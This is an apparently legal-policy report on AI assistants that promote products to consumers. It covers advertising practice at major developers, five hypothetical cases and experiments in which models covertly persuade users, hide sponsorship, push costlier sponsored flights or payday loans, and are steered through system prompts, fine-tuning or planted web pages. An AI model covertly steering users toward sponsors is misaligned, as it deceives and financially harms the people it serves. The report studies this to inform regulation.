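# Liability and disclosure rules for AI systems that advocate to consumers

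## What counts as advocacy by an AI assistant, and five test cases

AI assistants answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, and people use them to plan holidays, compare phones, find recipes and talk through personal troubles. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. An assistant that helps someone choose can also push them toward one option. A seller may have paid for the push, the assistant's maker may profit from it, or training may have produced it, intentionally or not. Neither the United States nor the European Union has one law that covers this conduct. The rules that might apply are spread across advertising law, consumer protection, contract law, professional regulation and the EU's AI Act, and lawmakers and courts developed most of them with human sellers and advisers in mind.

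Advocacy is output that favours a product, a seller or a view for a reason other than the user's request or interest, whether or not anyone intended it. Steering is a less obvious form of advocacy, in which the assistant shifts users' choices towards one option by how it selects, ranks or describes the options, even if every sentence in the answer is true.

An assistant is not advocating when a user asks for the best case for a vegan diet and it gives one, even though the answer is one-sided. It is also not advocating when a user asks which laptop suits video editing and it recommends only one, provided it chose that laptop because it fits the user's needs. An unrequested warning that two medicines interact badly also falls outside the definition, because its purpose is to keep the user safe.

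Honest errors are not advocacy either. An assistant that says a hotel has a swimming pool when it doesn't has made a mistake, and such mistakes will probably affect all hotels about equally. If they keep favoring the same chain, the pattern is advocacy, even though each instance looks like a mistake. A refusal, such as declining to write a fake review, normally promotes nothing. But an assistant that compares phone plans and refuses to include those that compete with its maker's partner is steering consumers toward that partner.

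Whether an output counts as advocacy depends on the reason for it, which the text seldom shows. Two assistants can recommend the same hotel in the same words, one because it suits the traveller and the other because the hotel paid. A practical test is whether the answer would have been the same without the payment, the instruction or the training. The company that runs the assistant can often make that comparison, but the traveller cannot.

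Commercial advocacy comes from payment or a company's own business interest. Trained-in advocacy comes from the model's training rather than from an instruction or advertisement added at the time of use. The two overlap, since a company can train a model to favour its own products.

Up to four parties are involved. The developer trains the model, and the deployer offers it to consumers in its own product. The advertiser pays for attention or for a recommendation, and the user is the consumer. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, whereas a travel site that builds a booking assistant on OpenAI's model is only a deployer. The EU's 2024 AI Act uses slightly different terms. Its "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Its "deployer" includes anyone who uses an AI system in a professional capacity, such as an employer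 who screens job applications with one.

### How advocacy gets into an answer

An assistant is built around a language model, which was trained on a very large body of text to produce plausible continuations. When a user types a question, the deployer's software gives the model standing instructions, the conversation so far, and often documents the software has just looked up. The model uses this input to write an answer, which the app displays along with anything else the deployer wants to show. Advocacy can enter at any of these stages or earlier, during training.

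The last test case is an advertisement shown beside the answer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT selects one. The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its content, and looks for advertisements with similar embeddings. A language model also uses the chat to suggest candidates. This process is separate from the system that writes the reply. Search Engine Land reports that, according to Asad Awan, OpenAI's head of monetisation, the answering model has no information about whether an advertisement is present and cannot refer to it unless the user asks about it.

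A deployer can introduce advocacy more directly through the system prompt, the standing instructions it places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Adding one line that tells the model to mention a certain hotel chain whenever travel comes up is enough to change answers for every user at once. Removing the line reverses the change, and a deployer that keeps old versions of the prompt has a written record of it.

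In a well-known case of an assistant raising a view unprompted, Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began on 14 May 2025 to answer unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's prompt on X without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and that the change broke company policy. The company did not name the person, but promised to publish Grok's system prompts and set up round-the-clock monitoring. The explanation is xAI's own, though it fits the episode's sudden start and quick end. Users caught the change within hours because the remarks had nothing to do with their questions. An instruction that took effect only when someone asked about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

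Sellers can also influence an assistant through retrieval. Many assistants search the web or a shop's catalogue before they answer, and the model then writes largely from the pages it retrieves. A seller can pay the deployer for a place among those pages, or bypass the deployer and plant material where the search will find it. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the assistant Claude, banned the use of Claude to build networks of fake sites meant to sway search engines and AI answers. The rule binds Anthropic's own customers, but it cannot stop somebody from building the same sites with other tools. An assistant that reads those sites may promote a product without its developer or deployer knowing that anyone wanted it to.

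Fine-tuning changes the model itself. A developer takes a model that can already hold a conversation and trains it further on chosen examples. To teach it to promote a brand, the developer gathers or writes conversations in which an assistant promotes the brand, then trains the model until its answers resemble them. The preference is then stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and there is no written instruction for an inspector to read. A deployer that builds a product on the model may not know the preference exists.

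Training can also give a model preferences that nobody planned. Some brands and opinions appear more often or more favorably in the training text than others, and the people whose ratings developers use to refine the model have tastes of their own. If a developer rewards confident recommendations, the model might keep naming the most famous brand simply because the training text contains the most confident statements about it. To an outsider, the result can look identical to a paid placement.

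### Advertising practice at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), logged-in adults see them on the Free tier and on Go, a low-cost subscription, but not on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Education tiers. Free users can opt out but then get fewer messages a day. OpenAI shows no advertisements to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18, and it said at the launch that none could appear near discussion of health, mental health or politics. It matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier interactions with advertisements. Advertisers get total views and clicks but do not see the conversations.

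The advertisements appear below the answer with the label "Sponsored". Snyder's *Advertising in AI Chatbots* reproduces screenshots from May 2026, in which a question about the best self-driving cars brought up a Volkswagen advertisement and a question about what to see in Washington DC brought up one for Hilton. The Volkswagen advertisement had a notice below it that advertisements do not influence answers, with a link to a fuller explanation. The link was missing below the Hilton advertisement. Snyder, who is privacy counsel at the NAI, a self-regulatory body of the advertising industry, approves of the format on the whole but objects that a disclosure does little to build understanding if users see it only some of the time.

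OpenAI has promised at each stage that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. The split between the advertising system and the answering model supports this promise at the moment of answering, because a model that never receives an advertisement cannot repeat it. The split does not rule out a commercial interest reaching the model earlier, through its training or its system prompt. The description of the split also comes from OpenAI. Snyder wants the separation between what a system recommends and what somebody has paid it to show to be verifiable, and a company's own description is not enough to verify it.

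OpenAI's advertising business grew fast. In May the company opened a self-service tool for buying advertisements, with a goal of $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). By August ChatGPT carried advertisements in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), dated 31 August, OpenAI reported advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, well below the year's goal. It also extended self-service buying to advertisers in Europe, India, the Middle East and North Africa. On 21 October it added 26 countries, for a total of 89, and reported more than 100,000 advertisers since the launch. Plus and Pro subscribers still saw no advertisements at that point, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场* (2026), a Chinese news report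 based on Reuters.

The advertising formats have moved closer to conversation. In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents with selected advertisers in the United States. A user who clicks on an advertisement can open a chat with the business's sponsored agent, ask follow-up questions and go on to the business's website. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, quotes OpenAI's assurance that this chat is labeled and separate from both ChatGPT's independent answers and the user's original conversation. The label may well work, but the advertiser's message now comes as dialogue inside the same app, from a program that can respond to the user's doubts. A picture format followed in October, which OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) illustrates with grocery advertisements on screen while ChatGPT generates an image.

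Google is following, starting with its search engine. It has tested advertisements in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. In December 2026, its AI division, Google DeepMind, was recruiting an engineering director to develop advertisements for the Gemini app, its main assistant. The job listing describes using several messages in a chat to match users with advertisements, according to *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026). Google later made the job title less explicit but didn't change the description of the work. *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) also describes a plan to identify commercial intent from conversations. A job listing shows only an intention, and neither report gives a launch date.

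Anthropic, by contrast, rejected advertisements in Claude in February 2026 and ran a Super Bowl campaign against those in ChatGPT. Its filing to go public in October showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year and no advertising model (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The filing also showed at least $269 billion in commitments for computing power. *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad*, in the trade publication Programmatic Spain, suggests that these commitments and the stock market listing could test the policy. Doing without advertisers removes one motive for advocacy, but a company that relies on subscriptions still has a motive to promote its own product.

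### The five cases

The cases that follow are hypothetical. They differ in who gains, in how the advocacy gets in and in whether anyone meant it to.

Case 1 is the paid mention. A user asks a travel assistant where to stay for three nights in Lisbon. A hotel chain has paid the deployer for recommendations, and the answer lists one of the chain's hotels first, in the same voice as the rest and without a label. The hotel may be good and the description accurate. Unlike the Hilton advertisement in ChatGPT, which appears in a box under the answer, the paid recommendation here is part of the answer.

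In case 2 (own product), no outsider pays for the recommendation. A user asks for a way to keep track of household receipts, and the assistant recommends its developer's paid subscription without mentioning that a free spreadsheet would do. The user probably knows which company makes the assistant, but may not know whether it recommended the subscription because it suits the task or because it helps the company meet its sales targets. This can happen even if the developer carries no advertisements.

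Case 3, the taught view, involves no money. A developer believes that people should eat less meat and fine-tunes its model to reflect that belief. A user who asks for a lasagne recipe gets one, plus a short argument for leaving out the beef. In a subtler version, the model just offers lentil lasagne first. If the developer's reason is animal welfare or the climate, this is advocacy by definition. If the reason is the user's health, the case is less clear, because the developer can reply that it is acting in the user's interest, though the user asked only for a recipe. Some developers publish specifications of how their models should behave, and a user could in principle check these for such a policy.

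Case 4 is the unintended preference. A model names one brand of running shoe far more often than equally good rivals. Nobody paid for this, instructed the model to do it, or selected training examples to produce it. The manufacturer benefits, perhaps without knowing it. A researcher then measures the preference and tells the developer, which decides that correcting it would cost too much and so knowingly keeps a preference that nobody designed.

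Case 5, the trusted companion, concerns a chatbot designed solely to provide company. A lonely user has talked to it every evening for months. One night it tells the user how much closer the two of them could be on the premium plan, which costs several hundred dollars a year. When the user hesitates, it raises the subject again the next evening. The pressure comes from the user's attachment to the chatbot. Very little is hidden, since the user knows that the upgrade costs money and roughly who receives it. OpenAI's advertising policy, which Snyder quotes, has safeguards against placing advertisements in "emotionally reliant contexts", but it governs advertisers in ChatGPT, and the seller here is the companion's own deployer.

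### Regulators and private claimants

A legal rule on any of these cases can be enforced against a company in two ways. The first is through a public authority acting on behalf of consumers in general. In the United States, this is mainly the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on unfair or deceptive acts or practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. In the European Union, it is mostly the member states' consumer authorities. An authority can typically seek an order to stop the practice and, in some circumstances, penalties or refunds. It does not usually have to identify a particular consumer who lost money.

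The other way is for a person to sue for compensation. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5, so American claimants rely on state consumer statutes, contract law, or the law of fraud and negligence, while European claimants go to a national court. Claimants must normally prove that the defendant's conduct caused them a loss. Conduct that interests a regulator can therefore leave an individual with little to claim. The guest in Lisbon who slept well at a fair price would have to show that, without the payment, the assistant would have named a different hotel, and that they would have booked it and been better off.

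## How far hidden promotion by a chatbot changes what people choose

Most of the legal rules that might apply to the five cases depend on how consumers behave. A regulator or court may have to decide whether a hidden promotion was likely to affect a purchase, which is roughly what American law means by "material". It may also need to know whether people could tell the promotion from ordinary advice, and whether a label would have helped. Research on persuasion by language models has dealt mostly with political and social opinions, so direct evidence about shopping is recent.

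### Steering book buyers

The study closest to case 1, the paid hotel mention, used books instead of hotels. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 2,012 American e-book readers, both with hypotheses and analysis plans registered in advance. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and picked one to receive. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, without telling participants. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books were on average no better, no more expensive and no more suitable than the rest, and a reader choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

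The first experiment, in January 2026, compared three ways of selling books. One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books moved to the top. Another chatted with an assistant that put the sponsored book first in a row of recommendations but described every book neutrally. A third group used the same chat, but the researchers had instructed the model to persuade people to take sponsored books. The second experiment, in February, kept the persuading assistant and varied disclosure. One group saw a warning that the chatbot would promote certain products, and a "Sponsored" label on each of those products. For the other group, the researchers told the model to hide its aim. The assistant ran on one of five frontier models of the time: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b.

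| Group | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Top of the results, no label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | First in the row, neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chat | Active persuasion, no label | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | Active persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | Active persuasion, aim hidden | 40.7% | 9.5% |

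The detection score is the share of books that were sponsored among those a participant named as promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference, since the rise of 4.4 percentage points could be due to chance. Instructing the models to persuade added another 34 points, and the five models did not differ significantly in how well they did so. This matters for the advertisements that OpenAI shows under ChatGPT's answers, because good placement alone seems to have a modest effect on whether people choose a sponsored item, at least for books, while an assistant that argues for the item has a large effect.

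The researchers coded the conversations to see how the models promoted sponsored books. The models used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books far more often than for other books, a gap of 96 points, and tied sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes. Outright invention was rare. But the tactics most strongly associated with the final choice discouraged readers from choosing unsponsored books, through caveats and short, flat descriptions. The association may not be causal, because the models chose their tactics to suit each conversation. Still, it poses a problem for rules that target false statements, since a lukewarm sentence about a rival novel is hard to call false.

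After choosing a book, participants could swap it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues infer that the persuading models had produced genuine conviction, but that seems too strong. Most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so few of them can have cared much about their choice, whether or not a model had persuaded them.

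The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group, where the change was not statistically significant. Roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book after persuasion therefore gave it up when they learned of the sponsorship.

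### How many of 1,000 buyers

Suppose 1,000 people each choose a book through the persuading chat. At the measured rate, 612 of them take a sponsored one. With search placement, 224 would have done so anyway:

612 − 224 = 388 buyers moved to a sponsored book.

Allowing for sampling error, the true number is between about 325 and 450. The estimate of 388 is a net figure, so if the chatbot put some people off sponsored books, it must have moved more than 388 towards them. Compared with the neutral chat, the shift is 344 buyers. When the model hides its aim, the shift is 183 (407 − 224).

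The same figures show why a single buyer would struggle in court. Of the 612 people who chose a sponsored book in the persuading chat, 388, or 63%, did so because of the persuasion. When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, the figure was 183 out of 407, or 45%. American civil claimants usually have to show that causation is more likely than not. If a court accepted such statistics at all, they would help a buyer who faced open persuasion but not one who faced hidden persuasion, because 45% falls short of that standard.

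The experiments did not measure any loss to buyers. Participants paid nothing for their book, and a sponsored title was as likely to suit them as any other. The stakes were also low, since the task took about eleven minutes and the most expensive book was priced at $10. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that people may weigh real purchases more carefully, that e-books may be a poor guide to electronics or financial products, and that one session cannot show whether repeated use makes people more trusting or more sceptical. They chose the sponsored books at random, which probably understates the effect, because a real advertiser would match products to people. The experiments also did not test the cruder tactic of leaving out rival products altogether, which an assistant in daily use could do. Unsponsored books filled four-fifths of the display in every group.

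### What models do when a system prompt favours a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt suggested giving priority to certain airlines but left the decision to the model. Each model had two comparable flights to offer, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

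This spread contrasts with the book experiments, where Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were about as persuasive as the other models. The tasks differ in that a sponsored book did the reader no harm, while a sponsored flight cost the traveller hundreds of dollars. The prompt's wording probably matters too. Some models resist a hint that works against the user, but that gives users little protection if the deployer can write a firmer prompt.

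The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64% on average) than to those who seemed poor (49%). *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study on twelve models, ten of them open-weight and outside the original set, and found the same pattern. With GPT-3.5, raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 points, while raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed it by at most 7.

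In a second test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative in at least some trials. GPT-5.1 did so in more than 90% of trials when it reasoned before answering, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in every trial. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights. The models usually gave the price, but on average they did not mention the sponsorship in 65% of the answers that included the alternative.

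The 65% should be treated with some caution because the exact figure depends on which language model judges the replies, in this case GPT-4o. When Maier and colleagues had several models judge the same 1,000 replies from their re-run, GPT-4o found hidden sponsorship in 33% of them and an open-weight model found it in 5%. The judges differed even on the simpler question of which flight the assistant had recommended, with sponsored rates ranging from 47% to 71%. The tendency to favour sponsors appeared under every judge.

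The worst results concern payday loans, which are short-term loans at very high cost. A user in financial distress asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders where this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never promoted them, but the other models that Wu and colleagues tested in this setting did so more than 60% of the time. In the re-run, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted the loans in all 200 trials, and the ten open-weight models did so in 958 out of 1,000. The re-run counted any reply that named a lender or a payday loan as promotion, even if the reply was a warning. The researchers who conducted it checked 30 replies by hand and estimated the resulting error at below 2%, but that sample is too small to rule out a somewhat larger error.

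A deployer cannot reliably protect its customers by adding one line to the prompt. When Wu and colleagues told models to serve only the customer, most recommended fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended more, often at rates above 90%. In the re-run, a similar instruction lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%.

A traveller who followed the advice in the flight tests would have lost at least $500 a ticket at the prices used, but no human customers took part, so nobody knows how many would have followed it. The book experiments measured people's choices but did not measure any loss. Evidence that a hidden sponsor costs consumers money would need a single experiment that measures both their choices and their losses.

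### Who notices

Only 22% of the book buyers in the persuading chat reported any bias, and only 15% in the chat with concealment. Those who did were usually right about which books the assistant had favoured (80% of the time in the persuading chat and 68% with concealment). The difficulty is in becoming suspicious at all, so few consumers would complain to a regulator.

When the models tried to hide their promotion, they toned down their tactics, and the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61% to 41%. A deployer afraid of exposure might accept the lower rate, since it is still nearly twice the rate for search.

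Software detects inserted advertisements better than people do, under favourable conditions. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained several detectors on answers from four AI search services, some with an advertisement inserted by a language model. They then tried to evade the detectors by having models write new advertisements that were either open or covert and appealed either to reason or to emotion. The best detector, which classifies an answer word by word, caught at least 98.8% of the advertisements in every style and raised about ten false alarms in more than 4,300 clean answers.

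Lighter detectors, which could run on a phone as ad blockers, did poorly on the covert styles. One common method, a random forest, caught 91% of the advertisements in the style it had trained on but missed more than half of the covert ones. Most of the detectors were also worse at finding advertisements written by newer models.

These tests suit the detector because every advertisement was a passage that named a product and was added to a finished answer. A detector of this kind looks for promotional wording, so it would have little to detect if the hotel chain had paid only to appear first in a list, or if the assistant had described the rival hotels less enthusiastically. It also cannot establish that anyone paid.

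A user can also try to block the steering without detecting it. Maier and colleagues added short requests to the traveller's message and measured the effect on all twelve models. The most successful request was for a neutral table of every flight, followed by the cheapest acceptable choice. It cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open-weight models, and from 53.0% to zero on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Telling the assistant to ignore any instruction to favour sponsors worked nearly as well. Asking it to act as an independent adviser was much less effective, with sponsored recommendations still at 20% on the open-weight models.

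The paper's title slightly overstates how much the table helps. The request that worked best also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which decides the choice when there are only two flights and one costs half as much. A traveller choosing a hotel on comfort, location and price has no such simple rule, and a table does not help if the system has already left out the best hotel. The defence also works only for people who know they need it, and Maier and colleagues do not expect it to help a borrower in distress.

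### Views that nobody asked about

The lasagne recipe in case 3 contains a short argument that the user did not request. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 people mock search results on one of four debated health topics, with either no AI summary or one that stressed the topic's benefits or its harms. Readers' attitudes moved towards the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to take a person from the middle of the group to around the 60th percentile.

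Summaries of harms also changed people's stated intentions and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. These are questionnaire answers, so they do not show that anyone went on to eat, buy or vote differently. Still, the effect on attitudes is not trivial for one short text on a page of other results.

A biased AI assistant can shift users' attitudes even when they do the writing themselves. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* describes two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an assistant offered slanted autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments for the same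 view, and that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

Conversation can have a larger effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked briefly with a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. The chatbot was instructed to argue for one side with facts and not to reveal that goal. Support for its side rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. The effect would probably be smaller for an average issue, because the study used issues on which earlier research had found people easy to persuade. The study also introduced the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, which gave participants more of a clue than a consumer would get from hidden promotion.

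### Whether labels help

In the book experiments, 61.2% of participants chose sponsored books without the warning and labels and 55.5% did with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is limited evidence against labels, because Salvi and colleagues had only enough participants to detect a change of about 10 points, and their standard errors are compatible with a fall of anywhere from zero to about 12 points. The labelled and unlabelled groups also took part in separate experiments, two to three weeks apart. But even a 12-point fall would leave about half the buyers with a sponsored book, more than twice the rate for search.

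The labels did not make the persuasion obvious either. After the full explanation, participants who had seen both the warning and the labels gave up their books at the same rate as those who had seen neither. The researchers suspect that participants read "Sponsored" as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's enthusiasm.

Lawmakers have so far favoured labels that tell people they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested such a label, shown as a card before the chat and a banner during it. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points, practically the same as without the label. Although 98% of participants remembered the label, it told them nothing new, because almost everyone in the unlabelled group also knew that they had talked to a chatbot.

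Another group saw the same card with the chatbot's actual instructions on it, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. The shift in attitudes fell by half, to 6.3 points. These participants also found the conversation more manipulative and supported stiffer penalties for the campaign behind it.

The influence of a flattering chatbot is harder to counter with a label. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a model instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These people trusted the chatbot slightly less and thought it less objective, but they were about as sure that they were in the right, and about as unwilling to apologise, as people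 who saw no banner. The data do not rule out a small benefit, but the warning had no detectable effect on how understood people felt, and the companion in case 5 uses that feeling to sell its premium plan. The study's conversations also lasted only eight messages, whereas the lonely user has been talking to the companion for months.

It isn't clear why disclosure halved the effect in the policy chats but did so little for the book buyers, who also knew that the chatbot would promote certain products. The policy card may have worked better because it quoted the instructions, including the order to conceal, while the book warning was general. Another possible reason is that people object to a hidden agenda on a political question but don't much mind a sponsored novel, particularly a free one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that their card combined the aim, the method and the concealment, so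 their experiment cannot separate their effects, and that users may stop paying attention to such a notice once they see it every day.

A notice of this kind also requires an instruction to quote. The travel site in case 1 could publish the line in its system prompt that favours the hotel chain. The model in case 4 keeps naming one brand of running shoe without any such line, so its developer could at most publish the researcher's measurement. Where instructions exist, the notice's accuracy depends on the deployer, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

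## Hidden advertising in United States law

The main federal rule on hidden advertising in the United States is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Its text does not mention sponsors, labels or recommendations. The FTC has supplied the details over several decades through policy statements, staff letters and settlements. Section 5 is binding law, while a policy statement describes how the Commission intends to apply it, a staff letter gives only the staff's view, and a settlement binds only those who sign it. Many of the cases on disguised advertising ended in settlements, so courts have tested only part of the FTC's interpretation.

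### Deception and unfairness

The FTC (1983) explained its test for deception in a letter to a congressional committee. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.

The FTC must show that a practice is likely to mislead consumers, but it need not show that anyone was actually misled or that the company intended to deceive. The overall impression matters more than any single sentence, so a set of true statements can still deceive. Leaving out a fact is deceptive only if it creates a false impression, and the FTC accepts that a seller may lawfully omit some facts that would have helped the buyer.

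A reading of an ad can be reasonable even if most consumers do not share it, though the FTC ignores outlandish readings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. When a company targets a particular group, such as the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the practice.

A claim or omission is "material" if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct. The FTC presumes materiality for express claims, for implied claims the seller intended, and for omissions when the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary buyer would need the information. Otherwise it may need evidence, such as a reliable survey. The FTC treats materiality and injury as the same thing, because a consumer who would have chosen differently has already been harmed. It could therefore act over the paid hotel in Lisbon even if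 no guest could win damages.

Recommendations raise a further difficulty because they are partly opinions. The FTC generally does not challenge honest opinions, but it can act if the speaker does not honestly hold the opinion or misrepresents its basis. It is hard to say whether a language model can honestly hold an opinion, but a regulator can avoid that question by examining the basis of the recommendation. An assistant misrepresents that basis if it presents a hotel as the best fit for the traveller when a payment determined the ranking.

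A practice can also break Section 5 by being unfair, even if it misleads nobody. According to a 2023 summary of the test by FTC staff, the practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh that injury. Travellers cannot avoid a payment they don't know about, but substantial injury is harder to establish than materiality. If the sponsored hotel is as good and as cheap as its rivals, there may be almost no injury. A sponsored flight that costs twice as much, as in the tests by Wu and colleagues, would make a much stronger unfairness case.

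### Paid search results

Like an assistant, a search engine chooses what to show in response to a question. In 2001 the campaign group Commercial Alert complained to the FTC that seven search companies, including Microsoft and AOL Time Warner, were inserting advertisements into their results without adequate disclosure. FTC staff (2002) recommended no formal action and did not decide whether the companies had broken the law, but they wrote to search companies to urge clear labels. The staff reasoned that users could reasonably expect impartial results because search engines had historically ranked sites by relevance, so a company that sold higher positions might have to tell users. They considered headings such as "Spotlight" and "Resources" too vague.

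The letter treated paid inclusion, where a site pays to be in the pool that the engine searches, more leniently than paid ranking. Paid inclusion can benefit users by widening the pool, but the company should explain it clearly, prominently disclose any effect on the ranking, and tell users if every site in the pool has paid. The distinction also fits assistants that look up documents before answering, since a seller could pay either to be among those documents or to be named first in the answer. The difference is less clear when an assistant reads twenty pages and names two hotels, because inclusion is worth much more when the pool is small.

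The evidence on materiality at the time was mixed. In a survey the staff cited, 80% of American internet users said it was important for search engines to disclose paid rankings, but only 30% said they would be less likely to use an engine that did so, and 56% said it would make no difference.

In 2013 FTC staff sent updated guidance to seven general search engines and 17 specialised ones for shopping, travel and local business, because paid results had become harder to recognise. The staff asked for visual cues such as shading or a border, and Ifrah Law notes that a text label had to accompany them. They also mentioned voice assistants and applied the principle to any future form of search. Engle (2013), who headed the FTC's advertising division, asked the specialised engines in a cover letter to make clear if results were based "at least in part on payment". That wording would cover a travel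 assistant that weighs commissions along with price and location.

### Advertisements that look like independent advice

The FTC itself adopted its staff's conclusion on search results in its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016), issued in December 2015. The statement covers native advertising, which is advertising in the style of the material around it. An advertisement is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about its nature or source and the mistake is likely to affect what they do. This holds even if every claim about the product is true.

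As early as 1967, the FTC considered a newspaper column that described local restaurants, their chefs and their prices. The column looked like an independent review but was advertising, and the FTC suggested printing the word "ADVERTISEMENT" close to it. In 1989 the FTC challenged a television programme called "Consumer Challenge", in which supposed investigative reporters examined a brand of sunglasses on behalf of the seller. In nearly every later case of this type, the FTC ordered the company to show the words "PAID ADVERTISEMENT" at the start of the programme and again whenever viewers heard how to order.

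Under its 2015 statement, the FTC presumes that a false appearance of independent review is material. It also considers a disclosure too late if it comes after the consumer has clicked, which would rule out a notice in the terms of service or on the hotel's booking page. The FTC does not require a label for obvious advertisements, or for products that appear in films or television programmes without any objective claim about them. Neither exception covers the travel assistant in case 1, because its answer looks like advice and describes the hotel.

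A label may also fail. The FTC warned in 1967 that an advertisement can copy an article so exactly that the word "advertisement" becomes meaningless. In the book experiments, "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on choices. A deployer therefore cannot assume that one word beside the hotel's name will correct the impression left by the rest of the answer.

The FTC's Endorsement Guides require clear disclosure when someone who recommends a product has a connection to the seller that consumers would not expect and that could affect how much weight they give the recommendation. In one case, employees of a public relations firm posed as ordinary players to review a client's games in Apple's app store. In another, the security company ADT paid experts who then discussed its products on television and radio as impartial reviewers. Both cases ended in consent orders, which are settlements that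 the FTC can enforce.

It is not settled whether an assistant is an "endorser" in this sense. The Guides define an endorsement as a message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the views or findings of someone other than the advertiser. The National Law Review's *FTC Disclosures Still a Focus in Interactive Media* (2026) reports that the FTC widened the definition in 2023 to cover virtual influencers, which are computer-generated personalities. A virtual influencer may not claim to love a coffee, since it cannot have tasted any, and by the same reasoning an assistant should not claim to have enjoyed a hotel.

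An assistant differs from a virtual influencer in that it usually has no public persona and makes recommendations on request. But the FTC could treat the deployer as the endorser, since users take the assistant's answer as the deployer's assessment of the hotels. The FTC would then not have to decide whether software has views. The FTC's letters to search engines lead to the same duty to disclose without using the word "endorser", so the classification probably matters less than it seems.

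### LendEDU and rankings for sale

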